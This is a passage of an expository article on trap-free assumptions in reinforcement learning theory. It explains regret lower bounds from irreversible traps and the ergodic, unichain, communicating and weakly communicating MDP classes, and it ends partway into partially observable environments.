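# Trap-free assumptions in Markov decision processes: ergodic and weakly communicating environments

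## What a trap is and why it defeats learning

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error. An agent takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Much of the field's theory consists of theorems that guarantee how much reward a learning method will collect in an environment it does not know at the outset. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) observes that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. The most common names for this assumption are "ergodic", "communicating" and "weakly communicating", and each refers to a condition on which situations an agent can reach from which others. These conditions rule out traps. A trap is a situation that the agent can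 enter but never leave, and from which it can no longer do as well as it once could.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) objects that most physical systems violate the trap-free assumption, because they would break before an agent had explored them to any reasonable extent. Theorists still make the assumption because the guarantees they want are impossible without some condition on the environment or some outside help, which can be proved in half a page.

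### A machine with two states

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward rule. At each step, the agent sees the current state and chooses an action. The environment then gives a reward and moves to a next state, possibly at random. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. All MDPs below have finitely many states and actions.

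A machine is either running or stopped, and it has two buttons, *a* and *b*. While the machine is running, button *a* gives a reward of 1 and keeps it running, and button *b* gives a reward of 0 and stops it permanently. Once it has stopped, both buttons give a reward of 0 and change nothing. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an MDP with this structure.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind depends only on the current state ("while the machine is running, press *a*"), and if the agent knows the MDP, it needs nothing more complex. An agent that has to learn how the buttons work needs a policy that depends on the whole history so far, since it has nothing else to learn from.

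### Discounting, gain and regret

Over an endless future the sum of the rewards can be infinite, so theorists score policies in other ways. One of them is discounting. The agent multiplies a reward that lies *n* steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. It is convenient to scale the sum by 1 − γ, so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1:

value of a policy from state *s* = (1 − γ) × expected sum of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

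Suppose an agent presses *a* fifty times and then presses *b*, which wrecks the machine at step 51. Its value is 1 − γ⁵⁰, compared with 1 for an agent that keeps pressing *a*. The mistake lowers the value by about 0.5 per cent when γ = 0.9 and 95 per cent when γ = 0.999. The loss is small for the short-sighted agent because it gives little weight to rewards after step 50.

The other common score is the gain, the average reward per step in the long run. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, write g\*(s) for the optimal gain from state *s*, the highest gain that any policy achieves from there. For the machine, g\*(running) = 1 and g\*(stopped) = 0. The rewards from any finite number of steps do not affect the gain. An agent that wastes its first million steps and then acts optimally still achieves the optimal gain, provided that those steps did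 no permanent damage.

As γ approaches 1, a policy's scaled discounted value approaches its gain. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains this with a decomposition that goes back to Miller and Veinott. The unscaled discounted value is the sum of the gain divided by 1 − γ, a "bias" that does not depend on γ and measures the advantage or disadvantage of the starting state, and an error that vanishes as γ tends to 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ leaves only the gain in the limit. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) stresses that the match is approximate for any fixed γ below 1. The best policy can change with γ, but *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) restates Blackwell's classical result that in a finite MDP at least one policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, and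 that such a policy also has the optimal gain. The best scaled value from a state s therefore tends to g\*(s).

Discounted value and gain both score a policy in an environment. To score learning, one needs a yardstick that says how much better the agent could have done, and the usual one is regret. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes it as a comparison with an agent that knows everything in advance and has the same amount of time. After *T* steps from a starting state *s*, the regret is

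T × g\*(s) − (rewards collected in the *T* steps)

The informed rival starts from the same state as the learner but then takes its own actions. If the learner wrecks the machine at step 1, the rival's machine is still running at step 1,000, and the gap between their total rewards keeps growing. Other standards restart the comparison at each step from the learner's current state. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent in a trap counts as acting optimally under such a standard.

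Every learner has some regret, because it must try things. Theorists ask for *sublinear* regret, a total that grows more slowly than *T*, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Suppose the stopped machine instead restarts by itself after ten steps, and the agent does not know which of the two buttons stops it. At worst the agent presses the wrong one, loses 1 for the press and 10 for the wait, and then knows which button to avoid. Its regret is at most 11, however long it runs. Almost any sensible learning method succeeds here, because the mistake causes only a limited loss.

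### Which irreversible moves are traps

Kosoy defines traps using the limit as γ tends to 1. Let V⁰(s) be the best scaled value from state *s* in this limit, and let Q⁰(s, x) be the best such value if the agent first takes action *x* in *s* and plays perfectly afterwards. The actions with the highest Q⁰ are those that do not enter traps; any other action lowers the long-run value the agent can achieve. In the original machine, Q⁰(running, *a*) = 1 and Q⁰(running, *b*) = 0, so button *b* leads into a trap, the stopped state, which has a lower long-run value than the running state.

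The immediate reward plays no part in this. In the formula for Q the reward of the present step carries a factor of 1 − γ, which goes to zero, and what remains is the average of V⁰ over the states to which the action may lead. Button *b* could pay a thousand on the way out and would still lead into a trap. The same calculation appears in the older theory of average reward, where V⁰ goes by the name of optimal gain. The first of the two optimality equations that Yu and Heidt set out is

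g\*(s) = the maximum, over actions, of the expected g\* of the next state

The other equation then selects the most rewarding of the actions that attain this maximum. Yu and Heidt note that the first equation becomes vacuous when g\* is the same in every state. This is the trap-free case, in which no action can lower the best achievable future and the agent need only attend to rewards.

Every trap is an irreversible move, but some irreversible moves are not traps. If the agent is sure to be able to get back to where it was, it can return and carry on, and the detour loses only a finite amount of reward, which disappears from the long-run average. To see how an irreversible move can be harmless, suppose that button *b*, instead of stopping the machine, permanently switches it into a second mode that also gives a reward of 1 per step. The agent can never return to the first mode, but it loses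 no reward.

*REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2009) gives an example in which the one-way door leads somewhere better. State 1 gives a reward of 1 − α per step and state 2 gives 1. In state 1, one action stays put and the other moves to state 2 with probability ε. No action leads back from state 2. The optimal gain is 1 from either state. An agent that starts in state 1 and keeps choosing the second action takes 1/ε steps on average to reach state 2 and loses α on each, for an average total loss of α/ε. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the loss is 10, however long the agent runs. If the reward in state 2 is cut to 0.5 and the transitions stay the same, the best policy from state 1 is to stay there and collect 0.9 per step, so the door becomes a trap. The transitions are therefore enough to identify the one-way doors, but identifying which of them are traps also requires the rewards.

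An agent may also fall into a trap by chance. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A safe route takes 20 steps. A direct route takes 10 but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The direct route earns more per trip on average, about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it completes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip. Always taking the safe route has a long-run value of 4 points per step. Taking the direct route once and the safe route from then on lowers that value to 3.96, because of the 1 per cent chance of destruction, so the direct route fails Kosoy's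 test even though the robot usually survives the trip.

The robot example also shows why the definition takes the limit as γ approaches 1. If the points for each trip arrive at its end, the direct route has the higher discounted value for every γ below about 0.9992. An agent with γ = 0.999 would therefore walk into the crowd every time, even if it knew all the odds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns more generally that when the environment does not allow recovery, even the policy that is optimal for discounted reward can have regret that grows in proportion to time, because it gives up reward in the distant future to get reward sooner.

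Because gain is a limit, the definition of a trap covers only avoidable permanent losses and ignores finite ones, however large. If the machine is bound to wear out within a thousand steps whatever the agent does, its optimal gain is 0 from the start, so no action enters a trap, including smashing the machine on the first day.

### Two worlds that look alike

So far, the agent could have known the environment. Learning becomes impossible when it doesn't know which action leads to the trap. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In world A, button *a* keeps the machine running and gives a reward of 1 per step, while button *b* stops it permanently. In world B, the buttons are swapped. The agent knows all this except which world it is in. If it makes no mistakes after the first press, its regret over *T* steps depends on that press as follows.

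| First press | Regret in world A | Regret in world B |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | T |
| *b* | T | 0 |

Before the first press, the agent has seen only a running machine, which looks the same in both worlds. So whatever method it uses, it must choose *b* with the same probability *p* in world A and world B. Its expected regret is at least *pT* in world A and at least (1 − *p*)*T* in world B. These bounds add up to *T*, so whatever *p* is, the expected regret is at least *T*/2 in at least one of the worlds. Later learning can't reduce this bound, because no later action can undo a wrong press.

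The example is old and is usually called "Heaven and Hell". In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the agent's first output determines whether all later rewards are 1 or 0, and the paper concludes that no single system can perform well in both environments. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) states that if either action is equally likely to be the right one, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least *T*/2. This follows from the same sum, since the average of *pT* and (1 − *p*)*T* is *T*/2 for every *p*.

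An agent that always presses *a* risks losing the whole of *T*, whereas one that chooses by tossing a fair coin loses *T*/2 in expectation in either world. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines the minimax regret of a finite set of MDPs as the smallest worst-case regret that a policy can achieve across the set. For these two worlds, with randomised policies, it is exactly *T*/2, so it grows from 500 after a thousand steps to 500,000 after a million. In the discounted version, the scaled regret is at least one half in one of the worlds for every γ, so raising γ does not help either.

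Lopsided beliefs can lower the agent's expected regret, but it still grows in proportion to *T*. If the agent has good grounds for being 99 per cent sure that *b* is the dangerous button, it presses *a*, which is the Bayes-optimal choice (the one with the highest expected reward given its beliefs), and its expected regret falls to *T*/100. In world B, where *a* is the dangerous button, its regret is still the full *T*.

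Regret is arguably a harsh measure here, since nobody could have chosen better on the evidence. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* raises this objection and suggests that it would be fairer to count the bad press as one wrong decision than as *T* lost rewards. This is surely right as a matter of blame, but the machine has still stopped and the rewards are still lost.

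The objection does show that regret measures the loss that knowledge of the environment would have prevented. In a single world, the first press of either button could trigger a fair coin toss inside the machine that decides whether it runs for ever or stops for ever. The expected reward over *T* steps is *T*/2, the same as for an agent guessing between worlds A and B, but the average regret is zero because an agent that knows the coin is fair can do no better. No policy could avoid the stopped state in this world, so both buttons pass Kosoy's test. In worlds A and B, an agent could avoid the stopped state if it knew which world it was in, but it has no safe way to find out.

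### A safe button and an untried one

In worlds A and B the agent has to gamble on its first move. To test whether this is the source of the trouble, suppose the agent can decline to gamble. It knows that button *c* gives a reward of 0.5 per press and changes nothing. Button *d* is untried, and pressing it permanently switches the machine to a mode that gives a reward of 1 per step in the good world and 0 in the bad world. This is closer to the situation that worries Plaut and colleagues, in which the agent can neither neglect an unexplored action, because it may lead to paradise, nor risk it, because it may equally lead to disaster.

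The best policy is to press *d* at once in the good world and never to press it in the bad world. Suppose the agent first presses *d* at step *k*. In the good world, it forgoes 0.5 on each of the *k* − 1 earlier steps, so its regret is (*k* − 1)/2. In the bad world, it forgoes 0.5 on every step from *k* to the end, so its regret is (*T* − *k* + 1)/2. These regrets add up to *T*/2 for every *k*, and also if the agent never presses *d*. Pressing *c* gives no information about which world the agent is in, so *k* has the same distribution in both worlds. The two expected regrets therefore also add up to *T*/2, and at least one of them is *T*/4 or more.

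Caution lowers the stakes in this variant, but regret still grows linearly with *T*. An agent that never experiments avoids the trap but forgoes half the available reward in the good world forever. Waiting before experimenting does not help, because each step of delay adds half a unit of regret in the good world and removes half a unit in the bad one. If the safe button *c* gives a reward of *w* instead of 0.5, the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee is *w*(1 − *w*)*T*. A policy achieves this by pressing *d* immediately with probability 1 − *w* and otherwise never pressing it. This regret is largest at *w* = 0.5, where it is 25 per cent of *T*; at *w* = 0.9 it is 9 per cent. It is zero only when *c* gives the maximum reward or none, since the agent then faces no dilemma.

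### A warning lamp

Suppose the machine in worlds A and B has a lamp that the agent can see before it presses anything. The lamp is red in world A, where *b* is the dangerous button, and green in world B. If the agent knows what the colors mean, it presses the correct button and has zero regret in both worlds. The trap is unchanged, but the agent can now tell the worlds apart before it acts.

The lamp need not be reliable. Let it show the right colour only three times out of four, independently at each step, and give the agent a harmless waiting button that pays 0. The agent watches for *n* steps and then goes by the majority of the colours. By a standard bound on such averages (Hoeffding's inequality), the majority is wrong with a probability of at most e^(−n/8). Waiting costs at most *n*, and a wrong verdict costs at most *T*, so the expected regret in either world is at most

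n + T × e^(−n/8)

When *T* is a million, watching for 111 steps keeps this total below 112, compared with 500,000 without the lamp. In general, if the agent watches for about 8 ln *T* steps, its regret grows only logarithmically with *T*, which is sublinear.

This set-up avoids the difficulty because the agent has a way of gathering evidence that it already knows to be harmless, and because it knows what the evidence means. The difficulty returns in full if the agent must also consider worlds in which the colours have the opposite meaning. A red lamp is then compatible with a dangerous *a* and with a dangerous *b*, no amount of watching distinguishes the two cases, and the table above applies again with *T*/2 in at least one of them. A lamp that only lights up after the press would be equally useless.

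### How far the proof reaches

Kosoy and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* both state the conclusion in terms of sets of environments. A set is learnable if a single learning method has sublinear regret in every member. The pair of worlds A and B is not learnable, so neither is any larger set that contains it, such as the set of all finite MDPs or the set of all computable environments. Each world on its own has a policy with no regret, the one that presses the right button, but no single policy does well in both. More memory or computing power would not help, because the agent lacks the information it needs when it chooses. The result holds even with two states, two buttons and no randomness.

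Bartlett and Tewari give a different reason why regret guarantees are unavailable for MDPs in general: the agent may end up in a state from which it cannot reach the most rewarding ones. On its own, this problem depends on how regret is defined, and it disappears if the informed rival has to start from the same state, as in Osband and Van Roy's definition. The two-world argument still applies under that definition, because its learner and rival already start from the same state and differ only in what they know.

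A set of environments can be learnable even if its members contain traps, so the proof does not show that traps always make learning impossible. A set with one member is always learnable, because the method can be the best policy for that member. For a larger example, give the machine a third button and let *b* stop it for good in every world of the set, while *a* and *c* give rewards of 0.4 and 0.9 in one world and 0.9 and 0.4 in the other. A method that never presses *b*, tries the other two once each and then keeps to the better one loses at most 0.5 in total. Every environment in this set has a trap, but the agent can learn all it needs without pressing *b*. The worlds with the readable lamp are a more interesting case, because the dangerous button differs from world to world and the agent has to find out which it is.

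Traps defeat learning only when two possible environments look the same for as long as the agent takes only actions that are safe in both, but require different actions at the point where its choice becomes irreversible. The argument also assumes that the agent has only one run. An agent that can rehearse in a faithful simulator, or restart after each failure, can press *b* once and learn what happens with only a bounded loss.

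## From ergodic to weakly communicating: the classes of environment

The simplest way to avoid the two-world argument is to exclude environments like worlds A and B from those the agent must handle. Whether an irreversible move is a trap depends on the rewards as well as the transitions, so a condition that excluded exactly the MDPs with traps would have to involve both. Theorists usually restrict the transitions alone, strongly enough to rule out traps whatever the rewards are. Several such conditions are common, and they differ greatly in how much else they rule out.

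These classes of environment all describe where an agent can end up if it follows a stationary policy, which chooses actions based only on the current state. Fixing such a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A state is recurrent if the chain, once there, keeps returning to it forever, and transient if the chain eventually leaves it for good. The recurrent states form one or more recurrent classes. A chain that enters a recurrent class never leaves it and keeps visiting every state in it.

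Take the machine that button *b* stops permanently. If the agent always presses *a*, "running" and "stopped" are separate recurrent classes, and the agent stays in whichever one it starts in. If it always presses *b*, "stopped" is the only recurrent class and "running" is transient. Because the policy affects which states are recurrent, it matters whether a definition's condition must hold under every policy or only under at least one.

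### The five classes

An MDP is

- *ergodic* if, under every stationary policy, all the states form a single recurrent class;
- *unichain* if every stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class, possibly with transient states besides;
- *communicating* if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second with positive probability;
- *weakly communicating* if it consists of a closed set of states that can all reach one another in this sense, plus possibly some states that are transient under every policy;
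- *multichain* in the general case, with no condition on which states can reach which.

A set of states is closed if no action leads out of it.

In *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2026) order four of these classes from least to most general: ergodic, unichain, weakly communicating and multichain. Each class contains the one before it. The communicating class also lies between the ergodic and weakly communicating classes, but neither it nor the unichain class contains the other.

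Most of these inclusions follow directly from the definitions, but the claim that unichain implies weakly communicating needs an argument. Suppose an MDP is not weakly communicating. Then it has two states *i* and *j*, each recurrent under some policy, such that no sequence of actions leads from *i* to *j*. Let R be the set of states that the agent can reach from *i*. No action leads out of R, and *j* is not in it. Under a policy that makes *j* recurrent, the recurrent class containing *j* cannot overlap with R, because the agent could then get from *i* to *j* through the overlap. A single policy can therefore keep the agent in that class if it starts at *j* and choose any actions in R. This policy has at least two recurrent classes, one containing *j* and one inside R, so the MDP is not unichain. Feinberg and Yang (2008), in *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes*,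 reach the same conclusion by decomposing the state space.

### Six small environments

The first environment has two states and two actions. One action leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 and to state 2 with probability 0.1, and the other swaps these probabilities. The agent can favour one state but cannot avoid the other, so this MDP is ergodic. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) describes such an MDP as "explorative by itself", meaning that the agent gathers data about every state without deliberately exploring.

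Now let the stopped machine restart by itself with probability 0.1 per step. Each state can reach the other, so the MDP is communicating. It is also unichain, because every policy keeps returning to the running state. But it is not ergodic, because an agent that always presses *a* never stops the machine and so never learns what happens when the machine is stopped.

A communicating MDP can fail to be unichain. In an MDP with two rooms, for example, the agent may be able to stay in either room or go to the other. The policy "always stay" has two recurrent classes, one for each room. Unichain is therefore a surprisingly strong condition, because a robot that can stand still in two places violates it, even if all its actions are reversible.

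In the opposite case, the agent starts in a hallway where every action leads into a single room with no exit. The room is the only recurrent class under every policy, so the MDP is unichain, but it is not communicating because the agent can never return to the hallway. If the hallway leads into the pair of rooms instead, the MDP is weakly communicating. It is not unichain, because the agent can stay in either room, and it is still not communicating, because the agent cannot return to the hallway.

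The original machine belongs to none of the four restricted classes. An agent can keep it running for ever, but once it stops, no action can restart it.

| Environment | Ergodic | Unichain | Communicating | Weakly communicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced mixing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Machine that restarts | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Two rooms | no | no | yes | yes |
| Hallway and one room | no | yes | no | yes |
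| Hallway and two rooms | no | no | no | yes |
| Machine that stops for good | no | no | no | no |

### Why the optimal gain is the same from every state

Weakly communicating MDPs have no traps because their optimal gain g\* is the same from every state. The proof starts with the closed set of mutually reachable states.

The definition requires only a positive probability of getting from one state to another, but the agent can in fact do so with certainty. Let the closed set have *m* states, and let the agent choose its actions at random, giving each a positive probability. From any state there is a route to the target of at most *m* − 1 steps, so the agent has at least some probability *q* > 0 of arriving within that many steps. If it fails, it is still in the closed set and can try again. It needs at most 1/*q* attempts on average, so its expected arrival time is at most (*m* − 1)/*q*.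 A policy that aims for the target will usually be much faster.

Let *s* be a state whose optimal gain is the highest in the closed set. From any other state in the set, the agent can travel to *s* and then act optimally. The journey takes finite time on average, so it does not affect the long-run average reward. The other state's optimal gain is therefore at least g\*(s), and since g\*(s) is the maximum, the two are equal.

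Suppose room 1 gives a reward of 0.2 per step, room 2 gives 0.9, and the door between them opens on one attempt in ten. An agent that starts in room 1 needs ten attempts on average and receives 0.7 less on each than it would in room 2, for an average total loss of 7. The optimal gain is 0.9 from both rooms.

This leaves the transient states, from which the agent is certain to enter the closed set eventually. To see this, start with the closed set and repeatedly add every state whose actions all have some chance of leading into the set built so far. This procedure eventually adds every transient state. If it stopped early, each remaining state would have an action that is sure to keep the agent among the remaining states, and a policy that used those actions would make some of them recurrent. So if there are *n* transient states, and *p* is the smallest non-zero transition probability, the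 agent has a chance of at least pⁿ of entering the closed set within any *n* steps, whatever it does. It therefore spends at most n/pⁿ steps among the transient states on average. The rewards there cannot affect the gain, and the best gain available in the closed set is the common one, so the best gain from every transient state is the common one too.

When g\* is the same in every state, no action can lower it, so no action is a trap by Kosoy's test. This holds for any bounded rewards, because the proof assumes nothing else about them.

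The first part of the proof also explains why many papers define communicating MDPs by their diameter, which is the largest expected time to get from one state to another using the fastest policy for that pair. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) calls an MDP communicating if its diameter is finite. The two rooms with the sticking door have a diameter of 10. Adding a hallway makes the diameter infinite, although the hallway does no harm. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* states that an MDP is also communicating exactly when every policy that gives all actions a positive probability keeps visiting every state.

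Only the *optimal* gain has to be the same from every starting state. The policy "always stay" has a gain of 0.2 from room 1 and 0.9 from room 2. But in a unichain MDP, each policy has a single gain, whatever the starting state, because all its paths end in the same recurrent class. This makes proofs considerably easier. Lee and Ryu study policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps in the direction that raises its average reward. Their formula for that direction has one sum over recurrent states and another over transient states, and they show that the second sum is zero in a unichain MDP. Most earlier convergence results for these methods cover only ergodic or unichain MDPs.

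In this proof, "harmless" means only that transient states do not affect the gain. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* remarks that most systems have a very small chance of running into a sequence of events that breaks them. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking at each step, whatever it does, and stays broken once it breaks. The broken state is then the only recurrent class under every policy, so the MDP is unichain and weakly communicating, and every state in which the robot still works is transient. No action leads into a trap in the formal sense, but only because every policy has the gain of a broken robot. A theorem about gain therefore gives no reason to prefer a robot that works well for a million steps to one that drives off a cliff at once.

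### Equal gain without weak communication

A weakly communicating MDP has the same optimal gain from every state, and any MDP with this property has no traps. Neither implication holds in reverse.

Bartlett and Tewari's one-way door from state 1 to the higher-reward state 2 is a counterexample to the first converse. Although it comes from a paper on weakly communicating MDPs, it is not weakly communicating, because the agent can also stay in state 1 for ever. Its optimal gain is still 1 from both states. The machine in which a fair coin toss at the first press determines whether it runs or stops for ever is a counterexample to the second converse. It has no trap, but its optimal gain is 0.5 before the toss and 1 or 0 after it.

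Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, gives a reason to assume weak communication rather than assuming equal gain, or the absence of traps, directly. He argues that weak communication, which he calls "weak accessibility", is the most general condition for equal gain that does not involve calculating the gain. He proves that if an MDP is not weakly communicating, the optimal gain differs between states for a set of reward functions with positive volume, so a random choice of rewards has a positive probability of producing such a difference. The proof, restated here with rewards instead of costs, takes two states *i* and *j* that can each be recurrent, where the agent cannot get from *i* to *j*. If the reward is high at *j* and almost zero everywhere else, an agent starting at *j* can keep returning there and collect a substantial average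 reward, which an agent starting at *i* cannot do. Slight changes to the rewards do not remove this difference, so the set of such reward functions has positive volume.

Tsitsiklis treats the remaining cases of equal gain as "numerical accidents". His example is an MDP with two unconnected parts whose optimal averages happen to coincide, which one can discover only by solving both parts. This description fits unconnected parts but not the one-way door, where the optimal gain is the same from both states whenever the reward in state 2 is at least as large as the reward in state 1. Two rewards drawn independently from the same continuous distribution meet this condition half the time. Equal gain can therefore persist when the rewards change, even without weak communication, but a learner can rely on it only if it has some information about where the good rewards are.

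### Checking which class an environment belongs to

One can check whether an MDP is communicating by drawing a graph with a point for each state and an arrow from one state to another whenever some action can lead there. The MDP is communicating if and only if this graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow the arrows from any point to any other. Two searches from any one state, one along the arrows and one against them, are enough to test this. The test only requires knowing which transition probabilities are zero.

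The test for weak communication is only slightly harder. The first step is to find the groups of mutually reachable states that no arrow leaves. If there is more than one, the MDP is not weakly communicating. If there is exactly one, the next step is to apply the procedure from the proof above, which adds states whose actions all have some chance of leading into the set. The MDP is weakly communicating if this adds every remaining state. Feinberg and Yang credit Kallenberg (2002) with an algorithm for the problem whose running time grows at most in proportion to A × N², where N is the number of states and A the number of state–action pairs.

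Checking the unichain condition is much harder, because it concerns all policies. An MDP with 20 states and three actions in each has about 3.5 billion deterministic stationary policies. Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether some policy has more than one recurrent class is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method. A policy with more than one recurrent class is easy to verify once found, but an efficient method of deciding whether one exists would also solve a large family of problems for which no such method is known.

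His proof turns 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into an MDP. In 3SAT, one is given a list of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*" and must decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. The MDP has two hubs, *a* and *b*, and a "true" state and a "false" state for each variable. From either of a variable's states, the agent chooses which hub to visit next. At hub *b*, the environment randomly picks a variable and the agent chooses one of its two states. At hub *a*, the environment randomly picks either a variable or a clause. If it picks a variable, the agent has the same choice as at *b*. If it picks a clause, the agent chooses one of the clause's three terms and goes to the matching state, for example the "false" state of *z* for "not *z*".

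A policy with two recurrent classes must run two loops that never meet, one through *a* and one through *b*. For each variable, one of its two states must then return to *a* and the other to *b*. Giving each variable the value whose state returns to *a* produces a complete truth assignment. Each clause must also lead back to *a*, so at least one of its terms must be true under this assignment. Such a policy therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Every state in this MDP can reach every other, so a graph search quickly shows that it has no traps. Determining whether the MDP is unichain is hard, but the answer doesn't affect whether mistakes are reversible.

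Whether an MDP is unichain depends on which arrows in its graph belong to the same action, as in the test for weak communication. Feinberg and Yang compare two MDPs that both have four states, three actions in each state, and an arrow from every state to every other. In the first, each action leads to a different one of the other three states. A policy can then move back and forth between states 1 and 2 if it starts in either, and between states 3 and 4 if it starts in either. These pairs are separate recurrent classes, so the MDP is not unichain. In the second, each action leads to two of the other three states with probability 0.5 each. Every recurrent class then needs at least three states, so two classes would need at least six. The MDP has only four, so it is unichain.

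Checking the unichain condition becomes easy in special cases. If the MDP has no randomness, one only needs to look for two loops that share no state. Feinberg and Yang add the case in which some state is recurrent under every policy, such as the empty buffer in many queueing models. Besides ensuring equal gain, the condition is useful when an agent must optimise its average reward subject to limits on other averages. Tsitsiklis notes that the condition then guarantees that some stationary policy is optimal, which may not be true without it.

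All these tests require knowing what each action can lead to. A designer with a model of the environment can use them, but a learner facing worlds A and B can find out where the actions lead only by trying them. The learner therefore cannot use the tests to verify beforehand that its environment is safe to explore.

### Where the definitions come from

The conditions predate the learning theorems that use them. In *Optimal decision procedures for finite Markov chains. Part II*, Bather (1973) studied "communicating systems" in which a controller tries to minimise average cost over an infinite horizon. He proved that an optimal policy exists if, from each state, some policy can lead to any other state with positive probability. He also showed how to split a general MDP into communicating parts and transient states, a decomposition that Yu and Heidt use in their learning algorithms.

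The weakly communicating class appears in Platzman's *Improved Conditions for Convergence in Undiscounted Markov Renewal Programming* (1977) under the name "simply connected". In a simply connected problem, each state is either transient under all policies or belongs to a single chain under some policy. Platzman noted that the property is easy to verify and makes the optimal gain independent of the starting state. He needed this to show that the bounds in a standard planning algorithm converge. Both he and Bather assumed that the controller knows the environment, so neither was concerned with an agent that makes mistakes while it learns. Later authors, including Tsitsiklis, and Boone and Zhang, usually cite Puterman's 1994 textbook *Markov Decision Processes* for the classification.

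Even "multichain" has two meanings. Lee and Ryu use it for the general case, which includes all the other classes. Feinberg and Yang call an MDP multichain if it is not unichain. By their definition, the two-room MDP is multichain, although the agent can undo everything it does there.

### What authors mean by "ergodic"

The word "ergodic" is more ambiguous, because some authors use it for a condition on every policy and others for a condition on a single policy. Bartlett and Tewari require every policy to have a single recurrent class that covers all the states. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* and Lee and Ryu also require the chain to be aperiodic, which excludes, for example, a chain that alternates forever between two states. Aperiodicity has no bearing on traps. In one proof, Bartlett and Tewari remove periodic behaviour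 by giving the agent a fixed chance of standing still at each step, and this does not add or remove any route between states.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* calls an MDP ergodic if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. This is the definition of a communicating MDP. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* requires a single policy that visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The two definitions are equivalent for finite MDPs, because acting at random in a communicating MDP meets this requirement. The paper describes its definition as the least demanding one and notes that other authors often require every policy to have the property. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* uses the same definition and extends it to partially observable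 environments.

Some authors also apply "ergodic" to states. Tsitsiklis calls a recurrent class an "ergodic class", and Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, divides states into ergodic and transient. In this usage, even the machine that stops for good has an ergodic state, the stopped one.

The two-room environment is ergodic if the definition requires only one suitable policy, but not if every policy must meet the condition. In an MDP that is ergodic in the stricter sense, an agent visits every state whatever policy it follows, so a learning method designed for such MDPs doesn't need to explore deliberately. In the two rooms, an agent using that method might stay in the room with a reward of 0.2 and never find the one with a reward of 0.9. It would then receive 0.7 less per step forever, even though it could have reached the better room.

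Extending lower bounds on regret from MDPs that are ergodic in the strict sense to all communicating MDPs took decades. According to the 2025 paper *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Agrawal and colleagues extended a classical bound to strictly ergodic MDPs in 1988. Their algorithm tried each policy in turn until the process returned to where it had started, which works only if the process returns under every policy. The paper reports that most later work on such bounds kept the strict assumption, and that the general communicating case remained open until its own solution. The bound for communicating MDPs is much more complicated, and computing it is hard in general.

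The ambiguity also affects how to read criticisms of the assumption. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* objects that almost all exploration methods presume ergodicity, and that authors present it as a harmless technicality. The paper uses "ergodic" in the looser sense, that the agent can get back from anywhere. If it meant that every policy visits every state, Bartlett and Tewari's regret bound for weakly communicating MDPs, proved three years earlier, would be an easy answer. But their assumption weakens the looser condition only enough to allow for a hallway at the start, and still excludes environments where a helicopter can crash beyond recovery.

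## Partly observed environments and recoverability

In every environment so far, the agent could see which state it was in. A robot with a faulty sensor cannot, and neither can a doctor who sees only a patient's symptoms. The standard model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose states are hidden from the agent. In the version used in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026), the agent chooses an action, the hidden state and the action determine a reward, and the environment draws a next state and a signal. The agent sees the signal but not the state or the reward. In many other versions it also sees the reward, and whether it does makes a large difference to traps.

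An agent that cannot see the state can still keep a belief state, or belief for short, which gives the probability of each hidden state in light of everything the agent has done and seen. After action *a* and signal *o*, Bayes' rule turns the belief *b* into a new belief *b′*:

b′(s′) = [sum over s of b(s) × P(s′, o | s, a)] / P(o | b, a)

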